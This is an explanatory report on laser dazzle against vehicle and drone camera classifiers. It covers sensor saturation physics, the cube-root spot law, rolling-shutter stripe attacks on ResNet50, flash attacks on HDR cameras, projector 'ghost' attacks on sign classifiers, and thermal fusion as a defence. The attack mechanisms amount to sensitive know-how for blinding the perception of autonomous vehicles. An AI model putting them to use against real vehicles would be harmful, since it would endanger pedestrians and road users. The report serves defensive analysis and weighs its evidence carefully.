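# Thermal sensor fusion as a defence of camera classifiers against laser dazzle: mechanisms, evidence and assurance

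## What are laser dazzle, thermal fusion and assurance?

Laser dazzle is the temporary loss of image information when laser light enters a camera. This matters because cars, drones and robots increasingly act on what a model recognises in a camera image, and no model can recognise a pedestrian in a region that has turned uniformly white. A common proposal is to add a thermal camera, which forms its image from the heat objects give off and so depends less on the light that the laser has swamped. Engineers call this combination thermal sensor fusion. Assurance means establishing, with evidence and stated assumptions, how far people can rely on the combined system.

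Suppose a car with forward-facing visible-light and thermal cameras is approaching a crossing at dusk. A pedestrian steps off the kerb while a laser shines into the visible-light camera. The car's software may contain a classifier, a model that gives an image or an object in it a label such as "pedestrian", or a detector, which also draws a box around each object it labels. The software has to find the pedestrian from one damaged picture and one that may be intact. *The Heat is On*, a paper by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues for a 2026 security conference, lists Zoox, Nuro and Waymo Via among the companies that have already put thermal cameras into their vehicles, mainly for night and fog.

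### How a visible camera turns light into numbers

Each pixel of a silicon image sensor works as a small well. During the exposure, arriving photons release electrons and the well collects them; afterwards the camera amplifies the charge and converts it to a whole number. Peng, Gemar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through Flare*, describe this chain for a camera that they want to protect from lasers by means of a special optical element. Leaving colour aside, their model of the recorded value *s* is

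s = min( s_max, ⌊ G · min( e_full, e + n ) + q ⌋ )

Here *e* is the number of electrons released by the light, *n* the number of unwanted electrons added by the sensor, *e_full* the most electrons the well can hold (its full-well capacity), *G* the gain of the amplifier, *q* a small rounding error and *s_max* the largest number the file format allows. In their simulated camera, about 56% of photons release an electron, the well holds 25,500 electrons and the gain is 0.37.

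A pixel is saturated when it has reached its maximum value and records no further differences in brightness. Each "min" in the formula sets a limit at which this can happen. With the figures above, a full well gives a value of 25,500 × 0.37, or about 9,435, which is far below the 16-bit file's maximum of 65,535. Software that searched for saturation by looking for 65,535 would therefore never find any.

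In an invented example, light from the pedestrian's coat releases 4,000 electrons in one pixel and light from the road behind releases 6,000 in the next. The camera records these as 1,480 and 2,220. If stray laser light releases another 10,000 electrons in each pixel, the values rise to 5,180 and 5,920. The picture is paler, but the difference is still 740, so software could stretch the contrast and find the edge of the coat. If the laser light instead releases 30,000 electrons in each pixel, both wells fill and both values clip at 9,435, which leaves no contrast between coat and road for software to recover.

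The camera's image signal processor (ISP), the hardware and software that turn raw readings into the image a model receives, comes after this point. It can correct colours and suppress noise, but it has no data from which to compute the missing difference. A restoration network, such as the one Peng and colleagues train, can fill a saturated patch with plausible content by learning what usually surrounds such patches. That may be good enough for a photograph, but in the car's case the network could replace a pedestrian with a plausible stretch of empty road.

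Apart from clipping, sensor readings also vary randomly. A noise model is a mathematical description of how readings are assumed to vary around the true signal. Peng and colleagues model photon arrivals with a Gaussian (bell-curve) approximation to the Poisson distribution, the standard description of photons arriving independently, because the approximation matched their sensor better. They add a Poisson term for electrons that leak into the well in darkness, a Gaussian term for the noise of reading out the pixel, and a uniform rounding error. They took the noise values from calibration of the sensor. Another camera, or the same camera with different processing, would need its own values, and any simulation or proof that uses a noise model depends on how well the model matches the camera.

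### Dazzle, damage and small perturbations

Dazzle ends when the laser is removed, because the next exposure starts with an empty well. Damage leaves pixels that no longer respond properly, and it takes far more light. According to Peng and colleagues, the damage threshold of a silicon sensor is typically a million to a billion times its saturation threshold, the amount of light that fills a single pixel. Over most of that range, a laser can spoil a picture without leaving a trace on the sensor, so an inspection after an accident might find the camera in perfect order.

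Engadget's *Why you should never point a laser pointer at a security camera* makes the same distinction for ordinary security cameras, between temporary glare or whiteout and permanently dead pixels. It cites a test by IPVM, a publication that reviews surveillance equipment, in which staff failed to cause any permanent damage with handheld lasers. The test is weak evidence about damage in general, because they failed partly because they couldn't hold the lasers steady. The result is still consistent with the physics, which implies that dazzle is much easier to produce than permanent damage.

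Dazzle also differs from adversarial perturbations, the focus of most research on attacks against image models. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, chosen to change its output. In the best-known version, each pixel changes by perhaps a few steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice. The image still contains the whole scene, and the attacker exploits how the model weighs it. Dazzle is visible and can push a pixel from nearly black to its maximum. It requires no knowledge of the model, and it removes information that a better model could have used. Training a classifier to resist small perturbations therefore gives no particular reason to expect it to resist dazzle, or vice versa.

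### How a thermal camera forms an image

The thermal camera in the car senses long-wave infrared (LWIR), radiation of about 8 to 14 micrometres, which objects at everyday temperatures emit by themselves. The wavelengths are more than ten times those of visible light, and ordinary glass is opaque to them. Makers therefore use lenses of germanium or zinc selenide, and a thermal camera cannot sit behind a normal windscreen as a visible one can. (Another class of thermal imager works in the mid-wave infrared, or MWIR, at about 3 to 5 micrometres. Most automotive cameras do not.)

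A thermal camera has an array of bolometers behind its lens. Each bolometer is a pixel that warms slightly when radiation falls on it, which changes its electrical resistance. The camera measures this change to produce a map of relative temperature, in which a person on a cool road stands out with or without visible light. Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe two processing stages that the raw map then goes through, which have no close counterpart in a visible-light camera. Both affect the image a model receives.

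Non-uniformity correction comes first. No two bolometers respond quite alike, and each one drifts as the camera itself warms or cools, so a wall of perfectly even temperature would appear speckled or striped. The camera compensates by giving every pixel its own gain and offset:

corrected value = gain × raw value + offset

and by adjusting these two numbers repeatedly. In some cameras a shutter closes for a moment, all pixels look at the same even surface, and the camera sets the corrections so that they agree. This interrupts the view, which is tolerable for a camera that watches a boiler and much less so for one that watches a road. Automotive cameras mostly use methods without a shutter, which estimate the corrections from the passing scene. Bhupathiraju and colleagues put the usual interval at two to five minutes, whereas a visible camera generally needs calibration only once for a given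 configuration. An error that enters the correction can stay in the picture until the next adjustment.

Equalization follows, because dividing the raw range evenly could hide small temperature differences. Automotive thermal cameras typically produce raw values of 14 or 16 bits, but detection models generally expect 8 bits, partly because developers train them first on ordinary colour photographs and then adapt them to thermal images. A 14-bit reading has 16,384 possible levels and an 8-bit one has 256, so an even division would put 64 raw levels into each shade of grey. A pedestrian 60 raw levels warmer than the road would then differ from it by about one shade.

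Equalization remaps the raw values unevenly to raise the contrast. The camera counts how many pixels hold each raw value (the histogram of the image) and gives more shades to the values that occur often. Full equalization would give most of the shades to a large, even stretch of road and amplify the noise in it. Plateau equalization prevents this by cutting off the peaks of the histogram at a set height, the plateau limit, and spreading the excess over the remaining values. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute this method to major automotive suppliers, including FLIR and BAE.

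The grey value of the pedestrian in the final image depends on her temperature and on that of everything else in view. A hot lorry entering the frame can change how she appears in the model's input even though nothing about her has changed, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues show that an attacker can provoke such changes deliberately. The camera's firmware, the software stored in the device that operates it, controls both the correction and the remapping. A firmware update can therefore alter either one while the lens, the sensor and the model stay the same.

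### Joining the two pictures, and scoring the result

Designers can combine the cameras' data at three stages. Early fusion joins the raw images, so the model receives three colour channels and one thermal channel for each point in the scene. The two images must line up closely, which takes some care when the cameras have different positions and lenses. In the car, the white patch from the laser then appears in three of the four input channels and affects the network from its first layer onwards.

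In middle fusion, separate layers first turn each image into features, which are internal numbers that respond to things like edges and body shapes. The network then merges these features in later layers. Most fusion models for road vehicles combine sensor data at the early or middle stage, according to Bhupathiraju and colleagues. The network learns during training how much weight to give each camera. If its training images contained no dazzle, it may not have learned to disregard a dazzled camera.

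Late fusion runs two complete models and combines their predictions by a rule, and the choice of rule can determine whether a car brakes. Suppose the visible model gives the pedestrian a confidence of 0.05, because its image is mostly white, and the thermal model gives her 0.90. The car reacts to anything above 0.5. Averaging the two yields 0.475, so the car drives on. Taking the higher of the two yields 0.90, so the car brakes, but under this rule it will also brake for every false alarm that either camera produces alone.

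The usual score for detectors is mAP@50, mean average precision at 50% overlap. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A predicted box the same size as the true one can therefore be shifted sideways by a third of its width and still count. The evaluator lowers the confidence threshold step by step and plots precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found). Average precision summarises this curve for one kind of object, and mAP@50 is the mean over all kinds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

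The score is suited to comparing models on the same images. It is a weak guide to performance at any one moment on the road, because a detector could score well across a thousand frames and still miss the pedestrian in each of the twenty that contain a laser. Reported changes can also be misread, because a fall from 0.80 to 0.40 is a loss of 50% relative to the starting score but of 40 percentage points on the scale.

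Attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack produces the error it aims at. It depends on what counts as a trial and as an error. One definition might count an attack as successful if the system misses a pedestrian in a single video frame, while a much stricter one might require it to lose her for long enough that the car does not brake. The rate is also less certain when there are few trials. Ten successes in ten trials give a rate of 100%, but an attack with a true rate of about 75% would produce that result more than one time in twenty.

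### Three claims that sound alike

"The car recognises pedestrians under laser dazzle" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest reading is that the system worked in a test, meaning that the detector found the pedestrian on certain days, with certain lasers, cameras and people. Good records are enough to support this reading because it only describes what happened.

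A stronger reading is that the system will work under stated conditions, for example at dusk, in dry weather, with one visible-wavelength laser and this version of the firmware. Supporting this claim requires generalising from the test results to untested cases. If the detector misses no pedestrian in 300 independent trials, one can say with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below about 1%. But this inference holds only if the trials resemble a random sample of the conditions in the claim, so 300 runs at dusk past the same mannequin in the same car park would not be enough.

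The last reading is that the system will work against an adversary who chooses the conditions, for which an average failure rate is no longer a useful measure. Suppose the detector fails in one out of every thousand combinations of laser, background and pedestrian. The car fails 0.1% of the time if the combination is random, but it may fail every time if an adversary can find and reproduce a bad one. Supporting this claim therefore requires searching for the worst case or proving that no failure exists within a stated set of disturbances. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate, and it covers only that set.

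Safety engineers put such claims into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptable for a defined use. Adding a thermal camera might make all three claims more credible for the car at the crossing, but evidence for one claim would still not be evidence for another.

### Dazzlers aimed at cameras in 2026

Dazzlers built to defeat cameras are in military service. McMahon (2026), in *Navy's Directed Energy Systems Integration Lab to Train Sailors on Laser Weapons*, an official US Navy article, describes the Optical Dazzling Interdictor, Navy (ODIN), whose laser is meant to blind the sensors of drones. It entered service in 2020, seven units are on ships, and a Navy laboratory in California completed the first course in operating and maintaining it in March 2026. Ellis-Jones (2026), in *These American Destroyers Are Equipped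 With Laser Weapons*, counts nine destroyers with lasers, including one with a more powerful weapon that can also dazzle and one whose ODIN unit is ashore for the training. Two of the ships with ODIN were deployed in support of operations against Iran in May 2026. A Navy official declined to tell him whether anyone had used the lasers there, so the public record does not show how well they work in combat.

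Companies are also developing laser dazzle. In July 2026 the American company NUBURU announced results from a trial at the Italian premises of Tekne, a maker of military vehicles and electronics. By its account, the laser achieved "complete suppression" of the cameras on two kinds of drone in every configuration the teams tried. The company also reported that in one scenario, a drone was meant to detect and track a person but failed to detect them as they came within about 20 metres of the target. This is similar to the situation at the crossing, where a camera also fails to detect a person.

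NUBURU wrote the announcement itself and had reasons to want a good result. It was waiting for the Italian government's permission to buy 70% of Tekne, and it used the same text to advertise the size of the market. It did not publish the number of trials, the detection rate with the laser off, or whether the detecting was done by software or by a person watching a screen. All the tests took place indoors, over at most about 100 metres, and NUBURU's statement that the data can support modelling for distances of kilometres is based on calculation. The company also cautions readers against treating the results as a representation of operational performance, and says the tests do not complete the qualification of a product. In a later summary of its year, NUBURU (2026) reported only "a loss of usable camera imagery during indoor tests".

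Read that way, the trial supports only the claim that a dazzler worked in a test. It did not measure how a car's detector would behave, and NUBURU reported nothing about a drone that also carried a thermal camera. The company plans devices that combine green, blue and infrared lasers, but has not said which part of the infrared they would use. Much of the infrared lies well short of the 8 to 14 micrometres that an automotive thermal camera senses. Ellis-Jones describes ODIN as able to confuse infrared seekers as well as visible cameras, also without naming a band. Developers of dazzlers are evidently not confining themselves to visible light, so anyone relying on the thermal camera being out of the laser's reach has to specify which lasers they mean.

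## How does laser light make a camera classifier fail?

A laser beam can whiten a large part of the picture, not just the few pixels on which the lens focuses it, because no lens sends all the light from one source to one point. The size of the white area depends mainly on the optics and the sensor. Whether the classifier fails depends on the size, position and shape of that area.

### From the lens to the saturated spot

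Light that passes through the round opening of a lens diffracts, spreading slightly into a bright centre with ever fainter rings around it. Some of it also scatters off dust, scratches and glass surfaces, and lands further out. The point spread function is the resulting pattern of brightness on the sensor from a single point of light. Every point in a scene produces such a pattern, but the outer parts are normally too faint to notice. A laser can be so bright that even the outer parts fill the wells of the pixels beneath them.

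The saturated area therefore grows as the laser gets brighter. Early experiments on infrared imagers produced a simple rule for this growth, which Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, apply to an ordinary webcam:

x_sat ∝ (I₀ / I_sat)^(1/3)

Here *x_sat* is the diameter of the saturated area, *I₀* is the laser's irradiance (its power per unit area) and *I_sat* is the irradiance at which a pixel saturates. The diameter grows as the cube root of *I₀*/*I_sat*. If the laser's irradiance increases by a factor of 1,000, the diameter increases by a factor of 10 and the area by a factor of 100. A spot 20 pixels across would grow to 200 pixels across, and the number of pixels it covers would rise from about 314 to about 31,400.

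Under the same rule, a filter that blocked 90% of the laser light would shrink the dazzle spot only to 46% of its former diameter.

Stein and Stern's formula correctly makes the spot's diameter proportional to the cube root of the irradiance, but their text mistakenly says "third power". Taken literally, that would mean a thousandfold rise in irradiance widens the spot a billion times. A later journal version, *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2025), keeps the formula and drops the phrase.

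The cube root comes from diffraction. Behind a round lens, the average brightness of the outer rings falls with the cube of the distance *r* from the centre. The edge of the saturated area lies where the laser light has become just too weak to saturate a pixel:

k · I₀ / r³ = I_sat, and so r = (k · I₀ / I_sat)^(1/3)

where *k* is a constant that depends on the lens. To saturate pixels twice as far out, the laser has to be eight times as bright. The experiments in *Laser dazzling of focal plane array cameras* (2007), one of the infrared studies, fit an expression derived from the point spread function in this way, although short pulses of high energy produced a strongly non-linear response.

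Benoist and Schleijpen (2014) compared a model of this kind with visible-light experiments on CCD cameras, an older type of digital camera, in *Modeling of the over-exposed pixel area of CCD cameras*. At relatively low irradiance, the spot's width grew with the cube root of irradiance, as predicted. At higher power it grew faster than the model predicted, probably because of scatter inside the camera. This is plausible because scattered light can fade more slowly with distance from the spot's centre than diffracted light. If it faded with the square of that distance, for example, a thousandfold rise in irradiance would make the spot about 32 times wider instead of 10.

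Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots*, studied how CMOS sensors, the type in most cameras today, respond to lasers too close for the usual long-distance approximation. They calculated that the saturated area grows as the irradiance to the power 0.64, so the diameter grows as the power 0.32, very near one third. Their measurements on one of two sensor designs agreed with the simulation to within 3%. The law is therefore a good first estimate for modern sensors too, but applying it to a particular camera requires knowing how much light that camera scatters. *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* reports tests in which cameras were dazzled at 24 power levels, and calculates each spot for diffraction alone, for scatter alone and for both together.

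The saturation level *I_sat* also depends on the camera's exposure time. A longer exposure gives each well more time to fill, so the same laser will produce a larger spot at dusk, when the camera exposes for longer, than at noon. The law describes only the fully saturated area, not the paler zone around it. A restoration network like the one in *Learning to See Through Dazzle* (2024) has to guess what was in the saturated area.

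### From missing pixels to a wrong label

A saturated patch removes evidence for the right label, and its outline adds evidence for wrong ones. ResNet50, the classifier that Stein and Stern attacked, is a network of 50 layers from 2015 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its first layers slide small filters across the image, which respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these responses into responses to textures and to parts such as a handle or a wheel. The network then averages over the whole picture and computes a score *z* for each label. A final step called softmax converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

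p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose the car at the crossing has a small classifier of this kind with three labels, and it scores the woman stepping off the kerb 5 for "pedestrian", 3 for "signpost" and 1 for "barrier". Softmax turns these scores into confidences of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If a saturated patch then hides her head and shoulders, the scores might fall to 2, 2 and 1, and the confidences would become 42%, 42% and 16%. The classifier can no longer distinguish her from a signpost, but its low confidence could serve as a warning.

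If the edges of the patch also resemble the rails of a barrier, the score for "barrier" might rise to 4. The confidences then become 11%, 11% and 79%, and the warning disappears. This kind of classifier has to choose one of its labels, however little of the object remains visible. A detector can also fail by drawing no box.

*Dazzling Evaluation of the Impact of a High-Repetition-Rate CO2 Pulsed Laser* (2024) reports that dazzle produced many false edges, which seriously disturbed recognition. That experiment used an infrared imager and an older method, which compares the outlines in an image with a stored template. But a neural network's first layers also respond to edges, so there is no obvious reason why it should be immune.

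### How pulsed light becomes stripes

A continuous laser usually makes a roundish spot, but a flickering one can make stripes across the whole picture because most CMOS cameras have a rolling shutter. Such a camera reads its rows of pixels in turn, so each row starts and ends its exposure slightly later than the row above it. Only the rows collecting light during a short flash record it. If the flash is bright enough to saturate those rows, they form a white stripe, and several flashes during one frame produce several stripes.

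The number of rows in a band depends on the camera:

R = t_exp / t_read

where *t_exp* is the exposure time of one row and *t_read* the time the camera takes to read one row. A camera that exposed each row for 1 millisecond and read a new one every 0.02 milliseconds would record bands of 50 rows. Stein and Stern measured 37 rows for their webcam. A camera with a global shutter exposes all its rows together and would record no stripes from the same light.

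Stein and Stern used a computer search to find arrangements of bands that would mislead ResNet50. The search required full access to the network and favoured arrangements that used few flashes to greatly increase the network's loss, which is the negative logarithm of its confidence in the correct label. For a coffee mug, they found that the classifier began to fail at a loss of about 2, or a confidence of about 14%. (Because the confidence is split among 1,000 labels, 14% can still be the highest.) The laser was not synchronised with the camera, so the bands appeared at a different height in each picture, and the search averaged over the possible heights.

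In simulation, the average attack success rate was about 90% across various objects that filled 15% to 90% of the view. Stein and Stern then put a real coffee mug in front of a laptop webcam in a dark room, and ResNet50 mislabelled it in 85% of 254 trials.

If the trials were independent, the sampling error on that figure would be about four percentage points either way. However, the mug, room, webcam and classifier stayed the same throughout, and the main change between trials was the position of the stripes. The figure is therefore fairly precise for that mug in that room, but it is very weak evidence about a second mug, and weaker still about a pedestrian. Stein and Stern chose darkness to give the classifier ideal conditions, but darkness also helps the laser, since no other light competes with it. They report no error rate with the laser off, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes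 the stripes caused. The simulation covers more objects, but its results depend on how closely the simulated stripes match real ones, which Stein and Stern put at 93%.

I would expect a reader to ask whether a 2015 classifier still matters.

It matters mainly for the mechanism. The stripes arise in the sensor, before any model receives the picture, so a newer model on the same camera would receive striped pictures too. We can't tell from these trials how well it would classify them.

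### Cameras that merge several exposures

Many cameras now use temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which builds each picture from several exposures. A short exposure keeps detail in bright areas, a long one keeps detail in the shadows, and the image signal processor merges them. This works only if the lighting stays much the same from one exposure to the next. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone deliberately uses flashing light to change the lighting between exposures.

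The tests used a flashlight, not a laser, so their results apply to laser dazzle only by analogy. A flickering laser could break the same assumption, but the tests didn't include one.

The flashes can add a lot of light to one exposure and little to another, so the processor has to merge contradictory versions of the scene. The merged picture can even come out darker, possibly because the processor discards a washed-out long exposure and keeps only short ones, which record almost nothing at night. Domeke and colleagues couldn't check this inside commercial cameras because the cameras' processing is secret.

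The indoor tests used seven cameras under four conditions: no added light, steady light of matched brightness, flashes at random frequencies, and the attack. The steady light and random flashes were controls for the effects of brightness alone and flicker alone. One camera, the Raspberry Pi HQ, ran without HDR for comparison. The table gives the share of frames that were at least 80% darker under the attack than under each control.

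| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Intermittent dark frames |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture dark |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Brighter than steady light, some dark frames against random flashes |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Brighter picture |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Brighter than steady light, slightly darker than random flashes |
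| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Local loss of contrast |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (no HDR) | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |

These percentages need careful interpretation because the control lights brightened the scene. In one comparison on the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light, 81.5 under random flashes and 9.0 under the attack. The attacked picture was therefore much darker than the controls but only about 20% darker than the undisturbed night scene. This is good evidence that the timing of the light matters, but weaker evidence of how much of the scene was lost.

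Results from the camera without HDR also complicate the explanation. At a threshold of 50% darkening, 27.0% of its frames qualified when compared with steady light and 30.3% when compared with random flashes, so flashing light can disturb a camera that doesn't merge exposures. Domeke and colleagues accept this and base their argument on the more extreme darkening, which was most frequent on cameras that use HDR or probably do. There is separate evidence from the Wyze camera, which switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does in poor visibility, in all 10 attack trials and none of the 20 control trials.

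The eighth device, tested outdoors in a parked car, was a comma 3X, a driver-assistance unit that runs the open-source software OpenPilot. Without the attack, its screen showed a green planned path when the way was clear and a red blocked path when an object was ahead. Under the attack, it showed neither. In the recorded video, the area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23.0% of frames. In the worst frame, the cone's contrast with the background, relative to the noise, fell by 90.8%.

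Domeke and colleagues state that these results do not show that object detection, sensor fusion, planning or control failed. They observed the video and the screen but had no access to what the software had recognised. The effect also depended strongly on darkness. In their daytime simulations, brightness changed by less than about 8% even in the most favourable arrangement.

The proposed remedy is to compare the exposures with each other and leave out one that doesn't fit. In simulated night scenes, this check caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases without rejecting any clean one, and it cut the median error in brightness from 60.46% to 12.60%. The simulation always corrupted only the long exposure, and a real attack might be harder to handle. The unoptimised software added about 109 milliseconds per picture, or more than three frames at 30 frames per second.

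### Three ways to measure dazzle

Contrast can be a misleading measure of a laser attack's effect. In the comma 3X trial with a pedestrian, the area around the person became brighter in every frame, and the measured contrast with the background rose. Higher contrast alone would suggest a better view, but the picture also contained glare and a dark band that hid part of the road.

The simplest way to measure dazzle is to count the saturated pixels, *N*, and calculate the diameter of a disc with the same area, 2√(N/π). This requires no test chart or model, and the result is directly comparable with the cube-root law. But the count leaves out the positions of the saturated pixels, as well as dark bands, faint glare and false edges.

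A pattern-recognition score measures how much usable information remains in the dazzled image. In one version, the camera views a chart of triangles that point up, down, left or right, and a program tries to identify each one's direction. Guessing would give 25% correct, so a score near that level means the information has been lost. Because the triangles cover the chart, the tester can also map where recognition fails. This test needs a more elaborate set-up, and a triangle on a white board is much easier to recognise than a pedestrian in a dark coat.

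Classifier accuracy is the measure closest to what matters for driving, but it is the hardest to generalise because it depends on the model, the labels and the pictures as well as on the light. It can also miss damage. If the confidence in "pedestrian" falls from 87% to 51%, the answer is still correct and the accuracy doesn't change, although a little more light might make the answer wrong. Accuracy must also be compared with a baseline measured with the laser off, because otherwise the errors of a classifier that already fails on 20% of the pictures would be attributed to the dazzle.

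The three measures can disagree because saturating the same number of pixels can affect an image in very different ways. In an image 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, a round spot 160 pixels across saturates about 20,100 pixels, or 3.4% of the image. If a pedestrian fills a rectangle 50 pixels wide and 150 high, the spot hides her completely when it is centred on her and not at all when it is in the sky. Two full-width stripes, each ten rows high, together saturate nearly the same number of pixels, 20,000. If both cross the pedestrian, they hide only 13% of her, but they add four long edges to the image.

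The infrared experiment in *Dazzling Evaluation of the Impact of a High-Repetition-Rate CO2 Pulsed Laser* supports this. When the target was about 1.55 times as far from the centre of the spot, recognition failed only at nearly four times the laser power. The cube-root law predicts a similar increase if the spot has to reach the target, since 1.55 cubed is 3.7. The agreement could be luck, because it rests on only two positions.

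### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

An attacker might want a specific wrong answer, for example to have a stop sign read as a particular other sign. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) measured how much harder this is than just preventing the right answer. They used a projector to add a pattern to the picture without blinding the camera. Bright light reflects between the elements of a lens and forms faint coloured shapes, called ghosts, away from the source. They found that a projector can place an image inside such a ghost. The camera's automatic exposure then helps the attacker by darkening the rest of the scene.

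A ghost can hold only a coarse grid of coloured blocks, so Man and colleagues measured how fine a grid each kind of attack requires. They simulated the attacks on a computer, using the Inception V3 network and the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A single coloured block produced a wrong label in 50% of cases, a 2 by 2 grid in 80%, and a 3 by 3 grid in all of them. Producing a label chosen in advance took a grid of about 15 by 15 for nearly complete success, and the success rate fell sharply at 10 by 10. With three colour values per block, a chosen label requires 675 adjustable values, compared with 27 for any wrong label.

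The difference makes sense because an attack causes a wrong label whenever any of the 999 other softmax scores overtakes the right one, but to cause a chosen label, the pattern has to raise that label's score above all the rest. Man and colleagues also placed no strict limit on how much a pattern could change the picture, so such attacks fall well outside the small changes that robustness certificates usually cover.

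To make a classifier output a chosen label, an attacker needs knowledge of the classifier as well as a detailed projected image. Against a classifier for eight American traffic signs, an attacker who knew the camera but not the classifier could make it report a chosen sign where there was none in at most 41% of physical trials, and report one sign as another in at most 34%. As the ghosts became coarser, these rates fell to 10% and zero. An attacker who also knew the classifier's internal workings could search for effective patterns and succeeded much more often. In outdoor tests at a junction with a real car, such an attacker made the classifier report a sign as a chosen different one in 51% of trials at dusk and 43% at night. At noon every attempt failed because sunlight overwhelmed the projector.

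Laser dazzle gives an attacker far less control than a projector does. A continuous laser produces a spot whose size depends on the optics, and a flickering one also lets the attacker choose a pattern of stripes. That may be enough to stop a classifier recognising an object, as happened with the mug in Stein and Stern's trials. But neither those trials nor the cube-root law gives reason to think that dazzle can reliably make a classifier output one particular label out of a thousand.

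For the car at the crossing, the easier attack may be enough, but some wrong labels are more dangerous than others. The car should still brake if the classifier labels the pedestrian a barrier, but it may drive on if the classifier labels her a shadow. An attack success rate that counts both as successes overstates the danger of the first mistake. To judge the risk, one would need to know which wrong labels dazzle tends to produce and how the car responds to each.

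## Why add a thermal camera instead of protecting the visible one?

Software cannot recover differences in brightness that a saturated pixel never recorded. A defence against dazzle therefore has to protect some of the visible camera's pixels from the laser light, as filters, split-channel cameras and optical masks do, or get the missing information from another source. A thermal camera is one such source, because it forms a picture from radiation that a visible laser does not emit.

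### Why a visible laser misses the thermal camera

A common green laser pointer emits light at 0.532 micrometres. The LWIR band runs from 8 to 14 micrometres, so even its shortest wavelength is 15 times as long. Because a laser emits nearly all its light at one wavelength, raising its power makes the green light brighter but adds almost nothing in the LWIR band.

The lens is an important part of this protection because visible laser light would warm the bolometers if it reached them. A germanium lens absorbs visible light and transmits LWIR. A zinc selenide lens transmits some visible light, so a camera that uses one depends more on its other filters and windows. The visible camera's glass lens transmits visible light and blocks most LWIR.

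The thermal camera also records radiation that objects emit themselves. A warm surface emits most strongly at a wavelength, in micrometres, of about 2,898 divided by its temperature in kelvin. For a coat at 25°C (298 kelvin), this is 9.7 micrometres, well inside the band. The total radiation rises with the fourth power of the temperature, so the coat emits about 23% more than an equally good emitter at 10°C, such as the road behind it. This difference exists in complete darkness and doesn't change when someone shines a green laser at the car. Running engines, exhausts and recently used tyres stand out for the same reason.

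The argument covers visible lasers only. Infrared lasers and strong heat sources can reach a thermal camera too.

### What a thermal image cannot supply

The black digits painted on a metal speed-limit sign have almost the same temperature as the white background and emit LWIR about equally well, so the number largely disappears from a thermal image. The sign's outline may still be visible, which could be enough to identify an octagonal stop sign but not to tell a limit of 30 from one of 50. A thermal image also lacks colour, which a car needs to interpret traffic lights.

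Objects at the temperature of their surroundings are also hard to see. A fallen branch or a cardboard box may never be much warmer than the road, and a parked car can cool to the same temperature overnight. Even people can blend in when the ground is warm. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (Gallagher and Oughton, 2022) describes this loss of contrast, called thermal crossover, as typically happening twice a day. It is worst for a drone looking straight down. A camera in a car has less trouble, because the horizon often provides a cooler background.

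Thermal images have lower resolution and more noise than visible ones, and their edges blur with distance. Developers also have fewer labelled thermal images for training. Gallagher and Oughton give these problems among their reasons for combining thermal images with visible ones, which supply colour, texture and context.

The value of the thermal camera therefore depends on what the car has to recognise. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two possible labels A and B,

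odds after = odds before × P(thermal image | A) / P(thermal image | B)

where the final ratio compares how likely the thermal image would be under each label. (The formula assumes that the two cameras' errors are independent once the true label is fixed.) Suppose the dazzled visible camera leaves odds of 1 to 4 that there is a pedestrian rather than empty road. If the thermal camera shows a warm, upright shape that is 100 times as likely with a pedestrian as without one, the odds become 25 to 1, or about 96%. For a sign that says either 30 or 50, the thermal image is about equally likely in both cases. The ratio is 1, and the odds stay where they were.

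An average over all classes can hide this difference. For example, a dazzled fusion system with an average precision of 0.8 for pedestrians and vehicles but zero for speed limits and traffic lights would have an mAP@50 of 0.4 over the four classes. A system that was mediocre at detecting all four could have the same score.

### Filters for a known laser

The simplest way to protect the visible camera is a fixed filter, which absorbs or reflects a chosen band of wavelengths and so shrinks the saturated spot that a laser in that band makes. The filter can do this while blocking little of the scene's light. Removing a band 25 nanometres wide would take only about 8% of light spread evenly between 400 and 700 nanometres.

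However, the filter does nothing against a laser outside its band. Ritt, Schwarz and Eberle (2019), in *Preventing image information loss of imaging sensors in case of laser dazzle*, note that lasers are now available at any visible wavelength, so no small set of filters can block them all. Each additional filter also blocks more light from the scene. For example, a filter for red lasers could dim a red LED traffic light, because the LED also emits most of its light in a narrow band.

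### Cameras split by wavelength

Ritt and colleagues at Fraunhofer IOSB, a German optics institute, built a camera that divides visible light among three black-and-white sensors. Two dichroic beam splitters, which reflect some wavelengths and transmit others, send blue, green and red light to separate sensors. Further filters remove stray light before it reaches each sensor. A single-wavelength laser can then saturate one sensor while the other two continue to record the scene.

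Ordinary colour cameras also divide light into red, green and blue, but they do it too weakly to stop a strong laser. The Fraunhofer researchers measure the difference as spectral separation:

separation = 10 · |log₁₀(T₁ / T₂)| decibels

Here *T₁* and *T₂* are the fractions of the laser's light that two channels let through. At 20 decibels (dB), one channel lets through 100 times as much as the other, and at 60 dB, a million times as much. An ordinary colour camera, which has tiny filters over the pixels of a single sensor, stayed below 20 dB. A commercial camera with three sensors reached 30 to 50 dB.

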